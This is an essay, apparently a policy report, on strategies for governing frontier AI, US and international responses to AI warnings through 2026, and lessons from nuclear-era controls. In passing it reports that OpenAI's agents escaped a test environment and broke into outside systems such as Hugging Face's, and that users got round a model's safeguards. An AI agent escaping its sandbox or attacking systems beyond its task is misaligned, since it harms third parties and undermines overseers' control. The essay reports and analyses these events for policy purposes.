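Supporters of racing doubt that rivals will keep any of these bargains. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in an interview that Ferguson quotes, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." The White House has declared "global AI dominance" a national aim. In May 2026 Anthropic called for export controls strong enough "to lock in a 12-24 month lead", which it said would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. Anthropic has an interest in keeping its competitors behind, but its argument does not depend on its motives.

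If AI does advance in jumps, being second could be disastrous, and a country would gain nothing by slowing down unless its rivals did too. A lead also gives a country time to work on safety and strengthen its defences. Anthropic gave more than 50 organisations early access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Even a few months could be valuable, because a defender has to repair every flaw while an attacker needs only one. The nuclear record offers this argument some support, since the United States did not use its four-year monopoly to attack the Soviet Union.

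A lead in AI is most dangerous when it is most valuable. If AI advances gradually, being a year ahead is useful but hardly decisive. If it advances in jumps, the country behind has a strong reason to attack before the leader makes one. The writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests in CFR's *The AI Trilemma* that a somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might even be stabilising, noting that atomic bombs have been used in war only when one country had them. His example shows that a monopoly can be dangerous, but the years in which the Soviets caught up were dangerous too.

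It is also doubtful that anyone could keep such a lead. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months. Stricter chip controls might lengthen the lead, but they would not stop spies from stealing a model or a developer from publishing one. Even Anthropic has not relied on a lead alone, and has also discussed a verified pause that would need Chinese laboratories to take part.

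### What would AI be for?

Each proposal implies an answer to Brodie's question, and each answer depends on something that may turn out to be false.

| Proposal | What it implies AI is for | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Ordinary uses, with superintelligence off limits to any country acting alone | Rivals can see and disrupt each other's projects |
| Détente | Uses that the United States and China both accept, with the strongest models kept from everyone else | China will bargain while it is behind |
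| Non-proliferation | The security of a few countries and the prosperity of the rest | Members of the club stop gaining from extra risks |
| International monopoly | Shared benefits, with no country owning the most advanced systems | Great powers will give up control |
| Staying ahead | Either time to prepare defences or lasting dominance | The lead lasts and does not provoke an attack |

People who want to stay ahead often don't make clear whether they want time to prepare or lasting dominance. A government that wants time could say how it will use it, and could negotiate while it has the advantage. If it wants lasting dominance, it has little to offer a rival, and the rival has good reason to assume the worst. The American position in 2026 contained both ideas, and a Chinese official trying to judge American intentions would find the word "dominance" hard to ignore.

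MAIM is the clearest answer because it specifies which kind of AI no country should build alone and what would happen if one tried. But it is meant to be temporary, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify. It would probably work better as a warning that rivals might resort to sabotage, and so as a reason to negotiate, than as a plan for sabotage.

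Brodie could count cities to show when more bombs would stop mattering, but nobody has found a comparable limit for AI. If such a limit exists, a country could stop racing once it got there, and either a club or a détente would be much easier to sustain. Without one, each advance gives the leader a reason to continue and its rivals a reason to interfere. Pruet and colleagues want research on whether AI's military value rises gradually or in jumps. This would help to choose between the proposals, although rival governments might not believe results from an American AI company.

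## Have warnings about AI changed what governments do?

The United States has chosen the strategy of staying ahead. Since 2023, AI researchers and company heads have often asked governments for other things, such as slower development, outside testing and the power to stop a dangerous system. Governments have responded with declarations, agreements that companies can leave, laws binding on companies, and money. In the table, "voluntary" means that a company faces no legal penalty for refusing.

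| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | An open letter asks for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models | Appeal |
| May 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on extinction | Appeal |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers to report safety tests of the largest models | Binding |
| November 2023 | Governments sign a declaration at Bletchley Park; Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes | Statement and spending |
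| November 2024 | A congressional commission calls for an AI programme like the Manhattan Project | Appeal |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Repeal |
| September 2025 | California adopts SB 53 | Binding |
| December 2025 | New York adopts the RAISE Act; Trump orders agencies to challenge state AI laws | Binding, with federal opposition |
| April 2026 | Anthropic briefs senior officials on its Mythos model | Private briefing |
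| 2 June 2026 | Trump invites developers to submit models for review before release | Voluntary |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models, then lifts the controls | Binding, but brief |
| 16 to 21 July 2026 | Hugging Face reports a break-in, and OpenAI admits that its agents were responsible | Incident |
| 21 to 23 July 2026 | Members of Congress introduce three bills on frontier AI | Proposals |
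| 28 July 2026 | Employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Appeal |
| August 2026 | The White House finalises its framework for testing models | Voluntary |
| 12 September 2026 | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Appeal |
| September 2026 | Twenty governments and the European Union call for control of frontier models | Statement |
| 25 September 2026 | The United States announces an AI dialogue with China | Talks |
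| 29 September 2026 | Six company heads sign a White House accord | Voluntary |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | New body |
| 16 October 2026 | US agencies publish ten practices for handling AI incidents | Voluntary |
| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres | Binding |

### The first wave of warnings

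In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major laboratory paused, and no government forced one to. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They named no policy that could be compared with later laws.

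These appeals had the most effect in Britain. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the three company heads six days before the May statement. Two weeks after the meeting, he announced the summit he held at Bletchley Park in November. His government also put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, which later became Britain's AI safety institute. It chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth was an investor whose newspaper essay that April had urged companies to slow down. Sunak announced the money partly to strengthen British industry, so he might have spent it without the warnings. But he probably would not have picked Hogarth, or held a summit on catastrophic risk, if he had not been listening to people who feared a catastrophe.

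Biden's order of October 2023 was stricter than anything Britain did. He used a 1950 law to make developers report their safety tests to the government. Petitions were only one influence on him, and an aide said that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to his worries. The order lasted less than fifteen months. Congress had never put the order's requirements into law, so Trump was able to revoke it on his first day in office.

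Support for the summit declarations also did not last long. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. At the next summit, in India, the White House official Michael Kratsios warned against focusing on "safety and speculative risks", according to Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill*.

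The safety institutes lasted longer. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but the European Commission proposed it in 2021, before either letter. Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

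### What the states made binding

The clearest case of expert advice becoming American law is in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers build in a way to shut down their models. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended that companies be more open about safety, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires all three. The academics had access to Newsom and reported before the legislature finished the bill. However, he chose them himself, after he had already rejected a tougher approach.

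The computing threshold in AI rules also shows experts' influence. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The same number appears in SB 53 and in a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for compulsory federal testing, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Three groups of officials are unlikely to have chosen it independently. The threshold remained in use after the order ended, though it will become less meaningful each year as training methods improve.

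New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that the Illinois auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is good. In September 2026 California also set up systems for certifying independent evaluators and registering auditors. These laws mostly make companies disclose what they are doing, which is far less than the pause called for in the 2023 letter.

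The federal government has tried to weaken the state laws. In December 2025 Trump told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" ones and consider withholding grants from states that had passed them. He argued that the country needed a single set of rules to keep pace with China, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Governors of both parties objected. Congress might still override the laws, because the main House bill on frontier safety began as a draft that would have suspended state rules on building AI models for three years.

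### How Washington began screening models

An AI model prompted the White House to act in 2026. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, its flaw-finding model. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that the briefing sharpened officials' existing concern about AI and national security. By early May, the White House was drafting an order on reviewing models before release. Trump postponed the order, then signed it on 2 June.

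Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to develop classified tests. Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing.

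There is a good case that Anthropic influenced the order, since it had access before the decision and the order's focus on hacking closely matches what Mythos could do. The main alternative explanation is that any government would worry about a tool for breaking into its computers, whoever told it about the tool. Anthropic also may not have been asking for this policy. Amodei responded to the order by proposing compulsory outside testing and letting governments block dangerous releases, and he got neither. The episode resembles 1941, when British calculations did more to advance the American bomb project than Einstein's letter had.

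Private access to officials soon had a larger effect. About two weeks after the order, Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the treasury secretary that users could get round the safeguards on Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it cut off public access everywhere. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added a safeguard (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The White House also persuaded OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to approved customers. That request was described as voluntary, but it was probably harder to refuse because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its product. Dean Ball, who wrote most of Trump's 2025 AI plan,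 complained that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

The secrecy continued. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The NSA took a key role, and its deputy director would not say which companies were participating, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. CAISI lost one director after four days and his successor after three months. Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests are or what happens to a model that does badly.

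### The break-in and the letters

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. A week later, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means to slow automated AI development.

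The letter could not have caused the first bills, because they came before it. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before deployment on 21 July, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The break-in also did not cause everything that followed it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, came from a draft published in early June. Warner had probably started work on his bill more than five days before he introduced it. The August testing framework was already due under the June order.

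The break-in had a clearer influence on what people wrote afterwards. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited it when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have government scientists develop ways to track and control AI agents (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). In October, US agencies advised developers to limit agents' access to networks and keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. That advice responds to a specific failure, and a one-sentence warning about extinction would have been too general to suggest it.

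Amodei's essay had more effect on companies than on the government. He asked the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators a place inside Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the promise the same day, while Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no commitments. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers of four companies then sued, claiming that a coordinated slowdown broke competition law. If the customers are right, companies may need a new law before they can slow down together without legal risk.

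Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and six company heads signed the White House accord. The companies accepted internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. They also promised to try to keep their AI from hacking systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The promise about hacking plainly reflects the summer's incidents. The auditors resemble Amodei's evaluators, but the June draft of the House bill already included outside audits, so their presence in the accord is weak evidence that his essay mattered. The accord left out his main request, to slow down.

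This evidence suggests that the break-in influenced the US government more than the letters did, but less than the Mythos briefing did. Trump could dismiss an executive's warning by questioning his motives, but OpenAI had nothing to gain from admitting that its agents had attacked another company. Years of warnings may still have helped officials see the break-in as a loss of control rather than ordinary hacking, though that effect is hard to measure.

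### From the accord to the new Congress

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. Clayton had already rejected a pause in an interview on 30 September, and the force's charter calls for dealing with threats without overregulating, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. Clayton compares AI with aviation, where the government promoted both the industry and safety. The model is reasonable, but so far the force can only make recommendations, while American aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

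The Federal Trade Commission does have the power to compel companies to provide documents. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their safeguards and recent incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The investigation concerns possible breaches of consumer law. Axios has reported that it began before OpenAI admitted the break-in, so the incidents did not start the inquiry, though they gave the commission more to ask about.

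Abroad, most responses were statements or talks. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists a new version of China's safety framework and the call by twenty governments and the European Union for control of frontier models. Axios reported that the American dialogue with China came out of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The employees had wanted international cooperation, but the two leaders also had trade and military disputes to settle, and a dialogue does not oblige either country to limit what it builds. In November VOA reported that they had agreed on human control of military AI, a narrower subject than the letter's.

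Congress produced many bills but no binding law on frontier safety. Eleven bills from the Great American AI Act, the package that included the FRONTIER Act, cleared a House committee during the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules. Some AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

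Common Dreams reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause and a ban after Alexandr Wang's warning in November. Both were already in the Sanders bill, so the warning drew attention to an existing proposal. Warnings may have had more influence on the FRONTIER Act. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been adding disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. The employees' letter was about such systems, although Amodei had also raised the subject in June.

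Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than its chief executive's public proposals. The company circulated it privately in October, according to that month's roundup by Lau and colleagues. The bill would let the Commerce Department seek a court order against a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, came from one of a few named causes, and threatened either $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have overridden California's SB 53. Safety campaigners objected, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds and revise the part about state laws. The episode gives some support to sceptics who think regulation could end up serving large companies. One of them is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who told TVW, a public-affairs channel, that centralised control of AI was the biggest danger.

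Washington adopted one binding rule in November, but AI safety warnings had little to do with it. The Commerce Department acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia had become caught up in a spying scandal and that members of both parties were attacking the department's record on exports to China. Amodei had long wanted tighter chip controls, so someone who looked only at the dates might have credited him with the rule.

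In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a safety law would need at least four Republican senators. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need eleven Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Ideas under discussion in early December included mandatory incident reports, continuous outside evaluation and a "kill switch", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

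### Warnings that feed a race

People who warn about AI usually say that it will be extremely powerful and that it may be extremely dangerous. A government can believe the first claim and ignore the second. Einstein's 1939 letter was also a warning, and it helped start a weapons programme.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence first. Five months earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay predicting that the US government would end up running such a project. He also warned that AI laboratories guarded their secrets badly and that nobody knew how to control superintelligence reliably. The commissioners may have taken the idea from him, but the comparison was common, so they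 could have got it elsewhere.

Congress did not set up the programme, but the comparison to the Manhattan Project persisted. Energy Secretary Chris Wright was using it by February 2025. That November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Wright's department inherited the original project's laboratories, so he could easily have thought of the comparison without the commission. The mission also has a different purpose, which is to apply AI to subjects such as medicine and electricity grids rather than to build superintelligence as fast as possible.

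The clearest sign of the opposite effect came in June 2026, when the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, called the abilities of frontier AI "akin to digital nuclear weapons" while explaining why his agency had to adopt the technology faster. That same month Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI, and also invited companies to submit their models for testing. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Clayton reasoned similarly in October, when he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

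Warnings about AI probably did not start the race to build it. Companies expected enormous profits, and American officials already feared losing to China. In July 2025, when Trump promised that America would win the AI race, his administration was promoting data centres and AI exports. The warnings gave officials another reason to do what they already wanted to do, and more frightening language to describe it.

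Federal spending follows the same pattern. A funding package that Congress advanced in January 2026 allowed CAISI up to $10 million and set aside at least $55 million for measuring AI at its parent agency (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By July, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. That is roughly 500 times CAISI's maximum, though the comparison is only a rough guide because the sums cover different periods and purposes. The Energy Department also announced nine new supercomputers (CSET, 2025) at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, three laboratories that descend from the Manhattan Project.

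Trump's 2027 budget proposal would raise military spending on AI and cut funding for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Two months after proposing the cut, he gave CISA a role in testing frontier models.

### What voters think

In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll in November, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

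The exit poll put two issues into one question, so a voter who feared superintelligence would have given the same answer as one who feared a higher electricity bill. The AP-NORC poll is better evidence of what people think about the pace of AI, but someone can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or children's use of chatbots. Neither poll shows that the open letters changed anyone's mind, since neither compared people who had heard their appeals with people who had not.

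In early December the group Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and with a budget of at least $1 million. That movement helped bring governments to negotiations but never won a freeze. The new campaigners may have a similar problem, because politicians can respond to public unease without restricting frontier AI, much as the 1963 test ban dealt with fallout without ending nuclear tests. In the month of the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of powering data centres.

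## What can a government do before it understands a technology?

American state laws on AI rely on disclosure partly because nobody yet knows which systems will be dangerous. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980. A government could easily change a technology's course early on, but it knows too little about the possible harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, people and companies depend on the technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his remark that by then "control has become costly and slow". Henry Smyth had made a similar point to Truman about the hydrogen bomb.

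Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices they could correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep several technologies available so they never depended on just one. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

Collingridge's dilemma is real but easy to overstate. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, points out that a new machine may do harm in familiar ways. A novel engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits known gases. The article also re-examines civil nuclear power, which Collingridge thought the clearest example of his dilemma. Engineers could not calculate the chance of a disaster accurately, but they could build several layers of protection into a small number of plants, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. Chernobyl, the worst accident, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually kill about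 4,000 more through cancer. By one estimate, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010.

The article concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters. It also lists AI among the hardest technologies to control, because the term "AI" covers many activities with different dangers. A single rule for all of them will probably be too broad or too narrow.

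### What is waiting worth?

Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Deploying it will bring a gain of 20 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, so deploying it now is worth 8 on average (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100). If the government first spends 2 on a study that reveals whether the technology is dangerous, it can deploy the technology only if it is safe. Waiting for the study is worth 16 on average (0.9 × 20 − 2).

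Economists call the value of what a government learns by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". In the example it is 10, because the study prevents a loss of 100 one time in ten. The OECD explains that this value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. If the government could undo the deployment at no cost, it could try the technology and see what happened. Waiting would still be worth 11 if the study caught the danger only half the time and raised no false alarms.

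A rival can make it better to deploy at once. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that another country deploys first while the government waits. If that happens, the government loses the gain of 20, still faces a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, and has already spent 2 on the study, so this outcome is worth −12. Waiting is then worth 2, the average of 16 and −12, whereas deploying at once is worth 8. The government does better to deploy at once, even though it knows that a study would make everyone safer. If its rival reasons in the same way, both will deploy without studying the technology first.

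An agreement to wait could restore most of the lost value, and it would not need perfect verification. If *p* is the chance that the rival deploys first, waiting is worth 16 − 28*p*, which is more than 8 as long as *p* is below about 29 per cent. The two governments would not have to agree on how dangerous the technology is. If neither feared that the other would deploy first, the study would be worthwhile at any risk above 2 per cent. One government could put the risk at 3 per cent and the other at 30, and both would have reason to sign.

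The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If being second meant a further loss of 50, because the winner could dominate the loser, waiting would be worthwhile only if *p* were below about 10 per cent. Verification would then have to be much better. There might also be no study that could reveal the danger.

Sometimes the only way to learn is to use the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who knows less than the firm it oversees, but who can learn by waiting and by letting the firm scale up. The safest policy in the model is a cap on how fast the firm may expand, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The firm cares less about harm than the public does, or gains more from success, so if it chooses to go slower than the cap, the public would want it to slow down too. The regulator can therefore safely leave that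 choice to the firm.

Their model has one regulator and no foreign rival, and they leave open who would set and enforce the limit. They think the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have done no significant harm and building them taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

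In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) likewise find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies rather than governments, describes a middle course in which a firm pays for a limited trial before committing. This works only if the trial is harmless, unlike the Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose fallout reached inhabited islands.

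### Measures that did not need a settled view

During the Cold War, governments took several measures that people with very different views of nuclear weapons could support.

| Measure | Begun | Did a rival have to consent? | Did people have to agree about the ultimate danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of foreign tests | 1947 | No | No. Supporters and opponents of a bigger arsenal both wanted to know what the Soviets had. |
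| Standing scientific advice | 1954 to 1957 | No | No. The advisers disagreed about the arms race itself. |
| Locks on weapons | 1962 | No | No. Nobody wanted a thief or a rogue officer to use a bomb. |
| Hotline | 1963 | Yes | No, but both leaders had to fear a war by mistake. |
| Numerical safety standards | 1968 | No | Only about which accident to prevent |
| Safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1957 and 1968 | Yes | Partly. Members had to accept that more nuclear-armed countries would be dangerous, but not that the existing arsenals were. |

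### Scientists in the White House

In March 1954 Eisenhower told a group of scientists that he was worried about a surprise attack. James Killian, the president of MIT, brought together about forty scientists and engineers to study the problem. In its February 1955 report, the panel urged the government to speed up work on long-range missiles, consider basing shorter-range ones at sea, and improve early warning.

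The panel's most useful proposal was to build the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, led the panel's work on intelligence, and in November 1954 he and Killian persuaded Eisenhower to approve the plane. From July 1956 its photographs gave the government evidence in place of guesses, and helped to show that the Soviets had far fewer long-range bombers than the US air force had feared. But the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, which contributed to the collapse of a summit in Paris two weeks later.

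After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Eisenhower made Killian his full-time science adviser. He also moved an existing committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee, which soon helped make a test ban look practical. Its members kept their jobs in universities and companies, so they could risk displeasing officials, and its chairman could speak to the president directly.

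Expert panels could also raise false alarms. In November 1957 the Gaither committee, another group Eisenhower commissioned, warned that Soviet missiles might leave American bombers almost completely vulnerable by 1959. In 1961 the Soviets still had only a handful of such missiles. Eisenhower was sceptical of the warning, partly because he had seen U-2 photographs that most of the committee had not.

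The science committee lasted only as long as presidents wanted independent advice. Several current and former members opposed Richard Nixon's missile defence plans, and in 1970 one member, the physicist Richard Garwin, testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that Nixon supported. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, along with the White House science office. Congress restored the office by law in 1976, but no comparable committee reported directly to a president until 1990.

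The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar for AI in nuclear systems. Participants at its roundtable complained that policymakers understand too little about current models to write precise rules, and that AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave in a crisis. The federation wants developers, officers, government laboratories and outside experts to have regular channels for reporting incidents and testing systems together. Nixon's example suggests that Congress should set up such a body by law, though a president could still ignore it.

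### Locks and safety standards

In December 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases in Europe found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with a lone American soldier on guard. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, were already working on a coded lock. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

A permissive action link is a lock that blocks part of a nuclear weapon's arming process until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Nobody has set off an American nuclear weapon without authority, but we do not know how many people would have tried if there had been no locks.

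Many officers disliked the locks because they feared that a weapon might not work in a war. The navy kept them off its submarine missiles, and until the 1990s a submarine's crew could physically launch without a code from outside. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the air force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to all zeros until 1977, which the air force denies. The Soviet Union feared that an attack might kill everyone able to order retaliation, so it built Perimetr, a semi-automatic system that could enable a launch without further orders once leaders had switched it on and certain conditions were met.

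Austin Long of MIT warns in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists that AI could tempt a leader who trusts neither his officers nor a successor to build something similar. The federation wants the United States to keep insisting that AI may never have authority to launch nuclear weapons. In another paper for the same event, Panda suggests checking the reliability of staff who run powerful military AI systems, much as the United States screens people who work with nuclear weapons.

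Locks do not prevent accidents like the one on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. A Sandia engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that only one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 1968 the Pentagon required that the chance of a new weapon exploding by accident be below one in a billion over the weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire.

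Nobody can test a billion bombs, so engineers had to estimate the chance of failure from the weapon's parts. If three switches must all fail, and each fails once in a thousand accidents, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion (0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001). This assumes the failures are independent. If one fire in ten thousand melts all three switches together, the chance in a fire is about one in ten thousand, or 100,000 times higher.

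In the 1970s Sandia's engineers found a way to deal with shared causes of failure. They put the parts needed to set off the bomb behind strong switches that respond only to a distinctive signal. They placed weaker parts that the bomb also needs next to the switches, so a fire should disable the bomb by destroying those parts before the switches can fail.

The standard gave engineers a target, but it did not make the government replace old weapons quickly. In 1990 the air force took one type of nuclear missile off its alert bombers over fears about fire, and that December three physicists told Congress that other weapons still needed safety improvements. Some proposals that Hatz reviews would set similar numerical limits for AI. Participants at the federation's roundtable cautioned that models can be excellent at one task and unexpectedly bad at another, so a general certificate of safety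 means little. The bomb designers had an easier job because they knew exactly which event they had to prevent.

### The hotline

Slow messages during the Cuban crisis convinced Washington and Moscow that they needed a direct link, which Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had both suggested earlier. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. It connected teleprinters by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio backup through Tangier. Each government wrote in its own language. They chose text over a telephone because leaders could misunderstand each other in conversation, and a written message gave them time to translate and think.

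During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carriers launched aircraft to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the aircraft were flying. The hotline was meant to prevent misunderstandings about such moves, though we cannot know what the Soviets would have done without the message.

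The hotline could not help if the people who might start a war were out of contact with their leaders, as the officers of B-59 had been. Leaders also had to want to use it and to believe what they read. Its designers wanted messages to arrive quickly, but they did not want leaders to answer instantly. A participant at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable similarly argued that slow communication between people can calm a crisis, and the federation warns that AI which speeds up decisions may remove the time to correct mistakes.

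### Detecting foreign tests

In September 1947 Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, told the air force to find a way to detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. Lewis Strauss had been pressing for this at the Atomic Energy Commission. The air force tried its methods on American tests in 1948 and had aircraft sampling the air for radioactive dust in time for the first Soviet test in August 1949.

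Scientists could tell from the dust what had happened because fission produces many radioactive substances that decay at different known rates. Half of the barium-140 decays in about 13 days, and half of the zirconium-95 in about 64. After 26 days, a quarter of the barium is left but about three-quarters of the zirconium. Scientists can calculate the date of the fission from these ratios. If all the substances give the same date, they probably came from a bomb, because a reactor produces them continuously over weeks or months.

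Even so, as Panda notes, analysts disagreed about whether the 1949 samples came from a test or an accident, and well after that year Truman still seems to have doubted that the Soviets had a bomb. A government therefore also needs people its leader will believe. Detection showed that the Soviets had exploded a bomb, but not how many they had or what they meant to do with them.

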